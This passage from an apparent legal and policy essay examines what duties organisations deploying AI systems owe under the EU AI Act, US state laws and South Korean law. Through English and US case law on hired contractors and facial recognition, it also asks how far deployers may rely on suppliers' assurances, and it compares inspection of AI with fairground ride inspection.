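| Register its use, and refuse to use an unregistered system | If the deployer is a public authority and the registration rules cover the system | 8 |
| Use the provider's information when assessing data protection risks | If data protection law requires an assessment | 9 |
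| Obtain authorisation from a court or similar authority, in advance or within 48 hours | If police use biometric identification after the event to search for a suspect or convicted person, with an exception for some initial identifications | 10 |
| Tell people that the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them | If Annex III lists the use | 11 |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Always | 12 |

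Article 26 does not require a deployer to test the system before the public encounters it, unless the provider's instructions call for a local test. Without such an instruction, the Act relies on the provider's testing beforehand and the deployer's monitoring afterwards.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, when they use any system listed in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how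 people can complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the national regulator, but under the Act it does not have to wait for approval. It may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or rely on one the provider made. Since the Omnibus, it may also refer to, or copy from, its data protection assessment. These shortcuts save a small council a lot of work, though an assessment borrowed from the provider could easily miss what is specific to the council's residents.

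### Duties that reach ordinary systems

Article 50 imposes disclosure duties whether or not a system is high-risk, and divides them between provider and deployer. The provider must design a chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must also mark its output in a form that other software can detect. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) confirms this division and lists the duties that fall to deployers.

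Deployers must tell people when they use a system to recognise emotions or to categorise people by their biometric data. They must also label deep fakes, which the Act defines broadly enough to include places and objects. A hotel that publishes a realistic AI-generated video of its pool would have to label it if viewers would otherwise take it for real footage. If AI writes a text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, the deployer must disclose this unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A council that lets AI write and publish flood advice without review would have to label it.

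Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI with an awareness of its risks. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level" of it. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the change by citing the burden on smaller firms. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says an organisation should document its training but need not certify each person's competence. For the hotel, a short session on how chatbots invent answers might be enough.

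Article 5 bans certain uses outright, and the bans apply to every deployer. For example, a shop may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

### When the duties start, and what a breach costs

The literacy duty and most of the bans have applied since February 2025, and Article 50 since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. New bans on AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent and on child abuse material took effect the same day. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. As of December 2026, none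 of the duties in the table above apply yet.

Some private deployers may not have to comply even after those dates. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the Omnibus explains that this exemption applies to a model as a whole rather than to each copy. If a developer sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, a shop that buys an identical copy in 2029 would seem to owe none of the Article 26 duties. The exemption may matter little for software that its developer updates every few weeks, but the Act does not define how large a change has to be to end the exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

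Breaching Article 26 or 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits rise to €35 million and 7% for breaching a ban under Article 5. Small and medium-sized companies face whichever figure is lower, so a guesthouse company with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000 for breaching Article 50. For breaches of Articles 26 and 50, the Omnibus extended this lower cap to larger firms with fewer than 750 employees. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

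These upper limits do not cover Articles 4 and 27, which the Act does not list among the breaches that attract the €15 million fine. Member states can still set penalties for breaching them, so the penalty for skipping a rights assessment may depend on the country. The people harmed do not receive the money from fines. They can complain to the regulator, but would normally have to rely on other law for compensation.

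### Five systems the public might meet

Under the EU AI Act, a hotel chatbot that answers guests' questions is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list that use. The company that built the chatbot must make sure guests know it is a chatbot. If the hotel commissioned it and launched it under its own name, the hotel may count as the provider and owe that duty itself. Otherwise, the hotel's main positive duty under the Act is to support its staff's AI literacy. The Act does not require the hotel to check what the chatbot tells guests about nuts in the granola, even though a wrong answer could kill a guest with a nut allergy.

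A shop that scans customers' faces and compares them with a list of suspected thieves is using remote biometric identification, which Annex III lists. The ban on live facial recognition in public places concerns law enforcement, so it would not normally stop the shop. From December 2027 the shop will owe the general Article 26 duties, and it will have to tell customers if the system helps make decisions about them, such as whom to turn away. As a private business, it does not have to carry out an Article 27 assessment. The deployer's disclosure duty in Article 50 does not apply either, because it covers systems that categorise people or read their emotions, not those that identify them. Data protection law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a facial recognition system meant to detect people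 barred by courts from its shops.

Annex III also lists tools that rank job applicants. The employer will have to tell applicants about the tool, keep its logs and have a competent person oversee it. A public employer, but not a private shop, will also have to do an Article 27 assessment. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. Annex III also covers tools used for internal promotions, and an employer must inform its workers and their representatives before using one. Data Protection Report notes that the draft guidelines treat software that only extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews as exempt from the high-risk duties.

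A hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients doctors see first has the most duties. It must meet the Article 26 duties from December 2027 and, if it is public or provides a public service, carry out an Article 27 assessment too. Annex III does not mention AI that the same hospital uses to find tumours on scans, so that tool is high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. In that case the duties start eight months later, Article 27 does not apply, and Article 26 does not require the hospital to tell patients that AI helped to read their scans. This difference is hard to defend on safety grounds, because missing a tumour can be as deadly as making an emergency patient wait too long.

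The Act gives the least guidance to the deployer of the fifth system, a robot performing in a shopping centre. Annex III has no entry for entertainment or for machines that move among crowds. A robot could still be high-risk as a regulated product if, for example, it used AI to avoid hitting people and machinery law required an outside assessment. But the Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and Article 26 is not one of them. Read literally, the Act also removes the literacy and disclosure duties for such a robot, so its deployer would have fewer duties under the Act than the deployer of a less hazardous robot.

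The EU is filling part of this gap through its Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. Manufacturers have to assess a machine's hazards, reduce them by design and supply instructions. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add rules for high-risk AI in machines, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These will mirror the AI Act's requirements for providers, including monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The shopping centre should therefore get a safer robot with better instructions, but these rules will not set the distance it must keep between children and the robot.

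General product safety law doesn't help much, since it is aimed at those who make and sell consumer products. Workplace safety law can go further. In Britain, for example, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from the risks of their business as far as is reasonably practicable. This general standard of care carries criminal penalties and applies to robots as it does to forklift trucks.

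Many other everyday systems, such as museum guides, translation kiosks and a council's chatbot for questions about rubbish collection, fall outside the high-risk list because they do not decide anything that Annex III covers. If the council used AI to decide who receives housing benefit, it would owe the full set of duties. The list mostly covers decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities. That is a sensible priority for a law concerned with discrimination, but it makes the list a poor guide to which systems can injure a passer-by.

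### Colorado's retreat from reasonable care

In the United States, Colorado tried to write a duty of care into an AI statute. Its 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and let people appeal against unfavourable decisions. If a deployer followed these rules, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the state's attorney general proved otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

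No deployer ever had to comply with the act. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which drops the duty of reasonable care and instead imposes disclosure duties from 1 January 2027.

Supporters of the change could argue that small deployers could not realistically check a system they had bought for bias, and that nobody knew what reasonable care would require of them. A deployer can much more easily tell whether it has sent a notice. Polis had also objected that the 2024 act regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent, whereas he thought discrimination law generally focused on intentional conduct. In December 2025, President Trump added federal pressure with an executive order that singled out Colorado's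 act as a law that might force AI models to give false answers. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers and landlords who use AI.

The argument against the change is that disclosure leaves much of the work of detecting bias to the person least able to do it. An applicant who learns that software helped to reject her still cannot compare her result with thousands of others, which is how bias usually shows. The deployer or developer could make that comparison, and the 2024 act gave both a reason to do so before anyone complained. This seems the better argument where decisions are numerous and hard to inspect individually, although it would have justified a lighter duty for small deployers more readily than the full programme of yearly assessments.

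The new act keeps one protection for deployers, a limit on how far a contract can shift liability for discrimination. Without it, a supplier of hiring software might require each customer to pay for every discrimination claim, including claims that arise from the supplier's own design. A small shop would have little power to refuse, and the supplier would have less reason to fix flaws in its design.

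Even the 2024 act would not have helped a child kicked by a robot or a guest misled about an allergen. Its duty of care was only to prevent discrimination, which is much narrower than the duty courts apply to the organiser of a public event.

### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI and companies that use someone else's AI to offer products or services. Both must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative AI, so a Korean hotel with a rented chatbot may have to give its guests a notice that EU law would normally require from the chatbot's provider. For "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, companies must also manage risks and arrange human supervision. However, an organisation that only uses a finished AI product in its own work may count as a user and have none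 of these duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

California's privacy regulator has made rules for companies that use software to make significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. A company must tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Companies already using such software must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules exempt public bodies and most small businesses, because the underlying privacy law covers mainly companies with annual revenue above roughly $27 million and those that trade heavily in personal data.

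The Californian rules also apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A shop whose manager reads the applications and makes the choice herself could use a ranking tool without owing these duties. In the EU, the same tool would still be high-risk. The shop would still have to follow separate Californian employment rules, in force since October 2025, which apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years.

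## How far a deployer may rely on the supplier's assurances

Most of what a deployer knows about an AI system comes from its supplier. A shopping centre can't take a rented robot apart to check its joints, and a hotel can't find out what text its chatbot's model was trained on. Both have to rely on the supplier's assurances for much of what they need to know, and the law allows this within limits. That reliance is reasonable if the deployer has first checked the assurances as a careful organisation in its position would.

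The closest English statutory equivalent of this test is a passage in the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 about visitors hurt by a contractor's faulty building or repair work. The occupier is not normally liable for the fault if it acted reasonably in using a contractor and took reasonable steps to check that the contractor was competent and had done the work properly. Courts can apply the passage to hired attractions only by analogy. An occupier that passes the test has met its own duty, and the visitor must seek compensation from the contractor. Passing the test would not protect an organisation whose duty is non-delegable.

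A supplier's assurances may concern its own competence, the safety of the product in the planned use, or its ability to pay if someone gets hurt. Evidence of one does not establish the others, but deployers easily confuse them because a single reassuring document, such as an insurance certificate, can seem to cover all three. A well-insured robot maker can supply a robot that is too heavy to perform safely among toddlers. The artist behind Dreamspace had toured for ten years but left no money for his victims.

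### Whether the supplier can pay

*Gwilliam v West Hertfordshire Hospitals NHS Trust and Others* (2002), a Court of Appeal case, concerns a splat-wall that a hospital hired for a fundraising fair in its grounds. People using a splat-wall bounce off a small trampoline and stick to a wall. The hospital's fundraising manager found the supplier, who traded as Club Entertainments, in the local telephone book. The finance department warned the manager that such an attraction needed extra insurance, so the hospital paid another £100 for the supplier to provide the staff, and expected the supplier's public liability insurance to cover the event.

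The supplier assembled the splat-wall badly. A visitor, Gwilliam, caught her foot in the covering of the padding in front of the trampoline and injured herself. The supplier's insurance had expired four days earlier, and he had not noticed. Gwilliam accepted £5,000 from him and sued the hospital for the rest of her claim's value, arguing that it should have checked that he was insured.

She lost, but the three appeal judges gave different reasons. Lord Woolf held that the hospital, as occupier, had to take reasonable care to find out whether the supplier was competent, which included asking about insurance, because the answer was evidence of competence. The hospital had asked, and the supplier had said he was insured, which was true at the time. Lord Woolf thought it reasonable to believe him without seeing the policy. Lord Justice Waller went further and held that on these facts the hospital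 had to take reasonable steps to see that the supplier could meet a claim, though he agreed that it did not have to inspect the policy. Lord Justice Sedley thought the hospital had to choose a competent contractor but owed no duty about insurance, because a lack of insurance does not cause injury. He suggested that otherwise a person who lends a garden for a village fete might have to compensate a visitor hurt by an uninsured stallholder's coconut shy.

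Later courts have mostly followed Sedley's approach. In *Naylor (T/A Mainstreet) v Payling* (2004), Waller, Latham and Neuberger ruled in favour of a nightclub owner whose security contractor was uninsured. Lewis, a law professor at Cardiff, reads that decision as establishing that there is no free-standing duty to check a contractor's insurance except in special circumstances. When the Court of Appeal later rejected Glaister's claim over the horse fair, it found no single rule in *Gwilliam* and preferred Sedley's approach.

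An English deployer therefore doesn't usually have to make sure that its AI supplier could pay for an accident, but it has good reasons to ask. Woolf's point about competence is still common sense, since a robot rental firm without insurance may be careless about other things too. A court may also make the deployer cover the share of a supplier who can't pay, as the council and the event company had to do after the Dreamspace accident. Asking for the policy itself takes little effort, and in *Gwilliam* the policy would have shown an expiry date before the fair.

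### Whether the supplier is competent

The nightclub owner in *Naylor* had to choose a competent security contractor. The court was satisfied because the contractor's doormen held licences from the local council, and the owner had no duty to enquire further unless the circumstances were exceptional. A licence is useful because an official body has already checked the person who holds it. Robot operators and chatbot builders have no equivalent, so their customers must make more enquiries themselves.

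A cricket club in Yorkshire found out too little about Chaos Encounter, the two-man stunt team that put on a pyrotechnic show at its fundraising event in November 1997. The team worked for no payment and had no written safety plans, according to Litigation Letter's *Cricket club liable for firework injury*. According to Case Judgments' *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club*, the team sank metal tubes into the ground and filled them with petrol. A helper, Bottomley, who had no training or experience, was to lower a plastic bag of gunpowder into each tube so that a colleague could fire it with a car battery. One tube exploded as he lowered a bag into it and burned him severely.

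The trial judge found that the team was amateurish in a field that demanded the highest professionalism, even if it had looked better to the club. He held the club liable for choosing it carelessly. The club appealed, arguing that it had taken enough care and that it owed no duty to a contractor's helper anyway. Estates Gazette's *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club and others* reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in 2003. The court accepted that an occupier who selects a competent contractor is usually not liable, and that the contractor's helper must then claim against the contractor. But it held that an occupier who wants something dangerous done on its land for its own benefit may also be liable, and that the club had not taken reasonable care in choosing the team.

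Reports of the case differ on insurance. Law Gazette's *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club (Secretary and Members) and others* presents the decision as imposing a duty to make sure that the team was insured. Lewis notes that the Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether there was a separate duty of this kind. On his reading, which fits the later cases better, the missing insurance was one more sign that the club had not looked into the team.

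The judges in *Bottomley* also drew on the rule that the duty is non-delegable for exceptionally dangerous work. In *Biffa Waste Services Ltd and Another v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese Gmbh*, May, Rimer and Stanley Burnton (2008) called that rule unsatisfactory and confined it to hazards that remain whatever precautions people take. The duty to choose a contractor carefully does not depend on that rule.

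A shopping centre that wants robots to perform martial arts is in much the same position as the club. It wants a dangerous act for its own benefit, and many of the firms offering such acts are new to the business. It could ask a firm how many shows it has run with this model of robot, who trained the operator, what accidents it has had, and whether it has a written plan for keeping people away from the robots. If the firm can't answer, the centre has a reason to doubt its assurances.

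### Whether the product is safe for the planned use

A competent supplier may still provide something unsafe, particularly if neither side has thought about how people will use it. This happened at a Royal Air Force "health and fun day", for which the Ministry of Defence had hired the company Corporate Leisure. In one relay game, teams had to get into an inflatable pool and fetch plastic fruit from about 18 inches (46 centimetres) of water. Several players in the first heat went in head first. According to the Law Gazette, a ministry photographer who filmed them told another spectator that someone would get hurt. In the next heat, a 21-year-old airman named Uren dived over the side, hit his head on the bottom and broke his neck, which paralysed him in all four limbs.

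Both organisations had written a risk assessment. Gledhill explains in *How team-building days can go wrong* that the supplier's assessment did not cover how players would get into the pool. The two organisations had never discussed who was responsible for safety, but the RAF's assessor assumed it was the supplier and wrote his own assessment without knowing how the game worked.

The first trial judge thought both assessments inadequate but dismissed the claim, because he considered the risk of serious injury small and the game socially valuable. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial in 2011. Lady Justice Smith doubted that he had judged the risk soundly, and held that an employer cannot delegate its duty to assess the risks its employees face. An inadequate assessment does not create liability by itself. The injured person must also show that a proper one would probably have led to a precaution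 that would probably have prevented the injury.

Foskett, who had decided the Dreamspace case, heard the retrial and found both organisations negligent in 2013. Keoghs' *Delegating the non delegable* (2013), a law firm's note on the judgment, reports that he called both assessments fatally flawed. A proper assessment would have identified the danger, and the simplest and cheapest answer was to forbid head-first entry. The ministry had argued that this would spoil the game, but witnesses said that much of the fun came from watching people struggle over the wet, slippery side, and people could have climbed over it feet first.

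The ministry was Uren's employer, and employers owe more than hosts owe their visitors. *Uren* therefore doesn't prove that a shopping centre must write its own assessment of a hired robot. The Law Gazette notes that even for employers, leaving the assessment to a supplier can be justifiable if the employer has satisfied itself that the supplier's assessment was thorough. That requires someone to read the assessment with the actual event in mind. The Chester-le-Street officials read the page the Dreamspace artist sent and thought it thin, but still let the event go ahead.

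The same gap can easily arise between the builder of a chatbot and a hotel that uses the chatbot. The builder may have tested for insults, leaked passwords and invented prices, while the hotel assumes that "tested for safety" includes answers about nut allergies. The hotel can notice that allergens are missing from the builder's list of tests without understanding the model, but it needs to know that guests ask about them, which the builder may not know.

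Smith also warned against assessment templates that award points for each risk, because a good total can give a false picture of the danger. Her warning applies to the long questionnaires that many organisations send to software suppliers. A chatbot builder could score 95 out of 100 and lose the other five points on the only question that matters to a guest with an allergy.

The date of a document also matters. In *Risk v Rose Bruford College* (2013), student organisers completed their risk assessments after a serious accident in an inflatable pool, but dated them six days before the event. The judge treated the pool assessment with "a substantial degree of scepticism". A deployer that collects its supplier's test reports only after a complaint will have the same trouble showing that it relied on them.

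### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police had an assurance from its supplier on the relevant subject, but it was not enough. The force used NeoFace, software from the Japanese company NEC, to compare faces in live camera footage with a watchlist of people it wanted to find. The force had deployed the system about 70 times when Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face had probably been scanned twice, challenged its use in court. One of his arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to give proper thought to the need to eliminate discrimination. Facial recognition programs can misidentify women and members of ethnic minorities more often than white men, and Bridges said the police had not looked into this.

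In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal reviewed what the police knew about their facial recognition software. A witness for the supplier had stated that NEC trained it on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, replied that he could not tell whether the software was biased without details of the training data, which NEC kept confidential for commercial reasons. Even a full account of the data would have been indirect evidence, because software can be trained on equal numbers of men and women and still make more mistakes with one group.

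The court held that the police had breached the duty because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The judges found NEC's secrecy understandable, but it did not release the police from the duty, which they could not delegate. The lower court had dismissed the claim in 2019, partly because there was no clear evidence that the software discriminated. In the presentation *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, recalls the appeal judges' reply that this put the cart before the horse, because the purpose of the duty is to make an authority look for information it might otherwise overlook.

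The police had also argued that an officer checked every match before approaching anyone. The judges did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, because people also misidentify faces. They declared the police's use of the system unlawful without finding that the system was biased.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the dilemma as whether the government or the person affected should have to test for discrimination and prove it. The court's answer seems right, because a man who walks past a police camera has no contract with the supplier and no access to the results for other people. The answer binds only public authorities, though. A shop that bought the same software would not owe the equality duty, and *Bridges* is at most an analogy in a negligence claim against it. Even for a public authority, the duty concerns how it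 decides and does not guarantee a particular outcome, as the barrister Goudie (2020) points out in *PSED*.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, independently tested the software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police without NEC's training data, and published the results in 2023. At the sensitivity setting the police used, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between ethnic groups or between men and women. At more sensitive settings, the software produced more false matches for Black people. The police therefore learned which settings to avoid, which they could not have learned from a general assurance that the training data was balanced.

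### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid asked its suppliers for even less. From 2012 to 2020 it used facial recognition technology from two outside companies in some stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. When the system found a match, it alerted employees, who might follow the customer, search her, order her to leave or call the police.

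The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the chain in December 2023. The FTC (2023) alleged that the chain had not tested the technology's accuracy before or after deployment, had not enforced the image quality the software needed, and had not properly trained the employees who used it. One supplier's contract expressly offered no warranty that the facial recognition was accurate. Such disclaimers are common in software contracts, but the chain should have understood from this one that it had no assurance to rely on.

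Security Magazine reports that the chain had also failed to "inquire about" the system's accuracy before deploying it. The system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched customers with people whom employees thousands of miles away had added to the database, and it flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country. Even a brief review of the alerts would have shown that the system was making mistakes. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones.

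Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), a law firm's analysis, explains that the FTC treated this as an unfair practice. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The agency also accused the chain of breaking a 2010 order by failing to supervise the companies that handled its customers' data. The chain had carried out many of its security checks on suppliers orally and kept no record of them.

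Rite Aid settled on the day the FTC sued. It had to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and tell its suppliers to do the same. Before using a similar system again, it would have to test it in conditions like those in its stores. It would then have to repeat the test every year and stop using the system if it could not control the risks. WRNJ Radio's *Rite Aid banned from using AI facial recognition after FTC says retailer* adds that the chief executive had to certify compliance annually. The order included no fine. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations about facial recognition. Rite Aid disputed them and said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores.

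FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wanted other companies to treat the order as "a baseline", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023). Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, well before the ban expired.

In later cases the agency turned to suppliers. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of advertising without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people. A week earlier the agency had settled with Evolv, which makes AI-based scanners that look for weapons at school doors, over claims that exaggerated what the scanners could detect. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a pupil. The settlement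 required Evolv to let some school customers cancel their contracts. A customer of either company could have asked the right question and received a confident written answer without learning whether the product worked as claimed.

### How much evidence to ask for

The courts required more evidence where the danger was greater. At the hospital fair, the supplier's word that it was insured was enough, and for doormen a council licence was enough. Where a team used petrol and gunpowder, the courts required real enquiries into the team. The police needed evidence about their software that they had gathered themselves or obtained from an independent source. No court or regulator has turned this into a general rule for AI, but the cases support a scale like the one below.

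| Worst harm the system could plausibly cause | What the deployer should have before the public meets the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance or a small loss | A written statement of the system's purpose and known limits, and any relevant certificate | A museum guide that gets a painter's dates wrong |
| A minor injury, or a serious loss that someone can put right | The supplier's test results for the same version and a similar use, including the failures | A tool that ranks job applicants, if a manager can reopen a rejected application |
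| Death, lasting injury, or a false accusation | Test results from someone the supplier does not control, in conditions close to the deployer's own | A robot that kicks near children, a program that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, or facial recognition that picks out suspected thieves |

In deciding how far to rely on a supplier's assurances, a deployer should give most weight to how much harm a mistake could do, but should also consider how many people are exposed and how likely someone is to notice the mistake in time. A patient whom software has put at the back of the queue can't see how it ranked the others, so they are less likely to notice a mistake than a museum visitor, who can look up the name it gives for a painter.

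A certificate may not cover what a deployer needs to know. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. A chatbot builder certified under it has shown an auditor that it has policies, responsible staff and a way of reviewing risks, but the auditor has not measured how often the chatbot is wrong about allergens. Before relying on any certificate, a deployer should find out who issued it, what they examined and which version of the product it covers.

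Test results are better evidence, provided that they contain more than a headline figure. Suppose a supplier reports that its facial recognition system flags one innocent customer in a thousand, and a shop has 5,000 customers a day. The system will produce about five false alerts daily. If one person on the shop's watchlist visits each day and the system recognises her nine times out of ten, it will also produce 0.9 correct alerts a day on average. About 85% of the people whom staff approach will be innocent, even though the supplier's figure is accurate. The shop can do this calculation itself, but only if it knows the rate of false matches, the conditions of the test, and whether the rate was higher for some groups.

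Independent testing addresses the risk that the supplier will choose flattering tests. A laboratory that the supplier selects and pays is only partly independent, so the deployer should ask who chose the test and whether the supplier could have withheld a bad result. Independent results also go out of date when the developer changes the model. None of this evidence fully replaces the deployer's own tests, since only the deployer has the floor, documents and visitors that the system will encounter.

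### Buyers too small to bargain

A guesthouse with twelve rooms can't evaluate a frontier model, the most capable kind of AI model, which even its developer does not fully understand. It accepts standard terms that it can't negotiate, and if it asked the developer for test data, it would probably get no reply. An independent evaluation could cost more than several years' subscription. On this view, the scale above requires documents that only governments and large companies can obtain, so small organisations will either ignore it or give up useful tools.

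Some of this is right, and the law already allows for it. Reasonable care depends on the circumstances, and Sedley's worry about the garden fete was about small hosts. But the cricket club was also small, and its stunt team was unpaid. The club's size did not excuse it, because it had chosen to hold a dangerous display. A small deployer can reasonably make simpler checks than a large one, but a dangerous system puts people in the same danger whatever the deployer's size.

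The guesthouse also needs to know much less than the objection supposes. It needs to know how often this chatbot, with these documents, gives a wrong answer about allergens, not whether the model could help with a cyberattack. A tester can measure this error rate from the outside by asking the chatbot questions, much as the National Physical Laboratory tested NeoFace. Buyers can share the cost through a trade association. If forty guesthouses use the same builder's chatbot and a test costs £8,000, each would pay £200. A shared test would not cover each guesthouse's own menu, but it would show whether the chatbot tends to guess when its documents contain no answer.

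Deployers will also get some documents without having to negotiate for them. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build systems on them. From December 2027, providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III will have to state in the instructions how accurate each system is. Neither rule helps the guesthouse much, because its chatbot is not high-risk and its contract is with the builder. The guesthouse can still ask the builder what information the model developer supplied, and treat a refusal as a reason to choose another builder.

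When a deployer cannot get the evidence it needs, it can restrict the system to uses that require less. The guesthouse could have the builder limit the chatbot to questions about parking, check-in times and the Wi-Fi password, and send any message about food or health to a person. A mistake would then only annoy a guest, and a written statement of the chatbot's limits would be enough evidence. Likewise, a shopping centre could hire a robot that waves from behind a barrier instead of one that kicks. This approach works only if the system stays within its limits, and language models sometimes answer questions they have been instructed to refuse.

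The remaining choice is not to deploy. For a robot show or a guesthouse chatbot this does little harm, since the centre can book a human performer and the guest can telephone. The choice is much harder for a small hospital whose patients wait weeks for someone to read their scans, because the delay also harms them. Such a hospital could reasonably use an imperfect screening tool if it makes fewer serious mistakes than the current arrangement. But the hospital would need a measured comparison to know that, and the supplier has an obvious interest in the result.

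## Inspecting a system before and during public use

A fairground operator gets drawings, manuals and test reports from the maker of its ride, but people also check the ride itself before it first carries passengers, at intervals afterwards, and every morning before it opens. Different people make these checks, and each check can find faults the others miss. An AI deployer can copy most of this arrangement, though it suits robots better than chatbots.

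### The layers of ride inspection

Ontario, Canada, puts nearly all the layers into one regulation. As first made, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 221/01* (2001) requires an operator to file drawings, operating instructions and maintenance schedules for each ride. A professional engineer must seal every document and state that the design follows the rules. This design review can find a beam that is too weak or a missing restraint. It would probably have stopped Dreamspace, whose anchorage failed even a simple calculation. It can't show whether the factory and the crew followed the drawings.

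Testing at first installation fills part of that gap. The dossier normally includes the results of either a prototype test, in which the manufacturer measures the forces on the first ride built to a design, or a field test on the particular ride. A manufacturer that considers both unnecessary has to explain why in writing. Once the crew has put the ride up, the operator compares it with the dossier, and then an inspector examines it.

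Ontario issues a permit only if the inspector finds the ride safe. The permit involves no further test, but nobody may run the ride without it, so an operator can't open without the earlier checks. The operator also needs a business licence, which requires an experienced mechanic and at least $1 million of liability insurance.

In Britain, the operator of a fairground ride hires its inspector. A competent person must inspect every ride once a year, according to *Employers of ride controllers*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE accepts inspectors who belong to the industry's registration scheme, but an operator that chooses someone else may have to show how it judged that person's competence. HSE's *Ride inspection* allows no grace period, so a ride must stop running if its yearly inspection lapses. Northern Ireland's regulator, HSENI, states in *Fairgrounds and amusement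 parks* that inspection bodies are responsible for the quality of their own work, while the person in control of the ride has overall responsibility for safety.

In *Amusement ride safety*, Woodcock, a professor who researches how people use and inspect rides, writes that a periodic inspection should bring an expert to the ride after a defect becomes noticeable and before it becomes dangerous. She points out that even an official inspector only looks at the ride. Finding a crack beneath the surface takes ultrasound or a similar technique, which a specialist applies separately. At the Ohio State Fair in 2017, inspectors passed the Fire Ball ride hours before hidden corrosion broke it apart and killed a passenger. HSE's *National Fairground Inspection Team (NFIT) Sector Workplan 2022/2023* records problems with some specialists' choice of technique, competence, diligence and interpretation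 of results.

A yearly visit also can't establish whether the crew put back every bolt when the fair moved last weekend. Woodcock writes that the annual inspector can only judge whether the operator has a reliable process for doing so. In its plan, HSE warns inspectors that crews on one type of travelling ride typically replace lost connecting pins with threaded bolts, which can fail early. Some American states therefore inspect rides after every move. The Florida Senate's *Safety standards for amusement rides* (2024) generally requires a new permit and a new state inspection each time a travelling ride changes location. Rhode Island also inspects large temporary rides at each site, but the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Inspection of operations* lets a ride with a valid permit open if the state fails to schedule the visit within 14 business days.

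Amusement ride operators are responsible for checking their rides each day. ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, describes this check in standard F770, which several American states have written into law. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Ownership, Operation, Maintenance, and Inspection of Amusement Rides* (2023) requires a signed inspection before the ride carries anyone that day. Staff look at restraints, latches, fences, exits and signs, test the brakes, safety devices and communication equipment, and run at least one full cycle without passengers. If the ride stops unexpectedly because of a malfunction, a modification or the weather, they must inspect the affected part and run another empty cycle. These checks catch problems such as a latch that broke overnight or a gate left open, but they won't find corrosion inside a steel arm.

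### Who inspects in the United States

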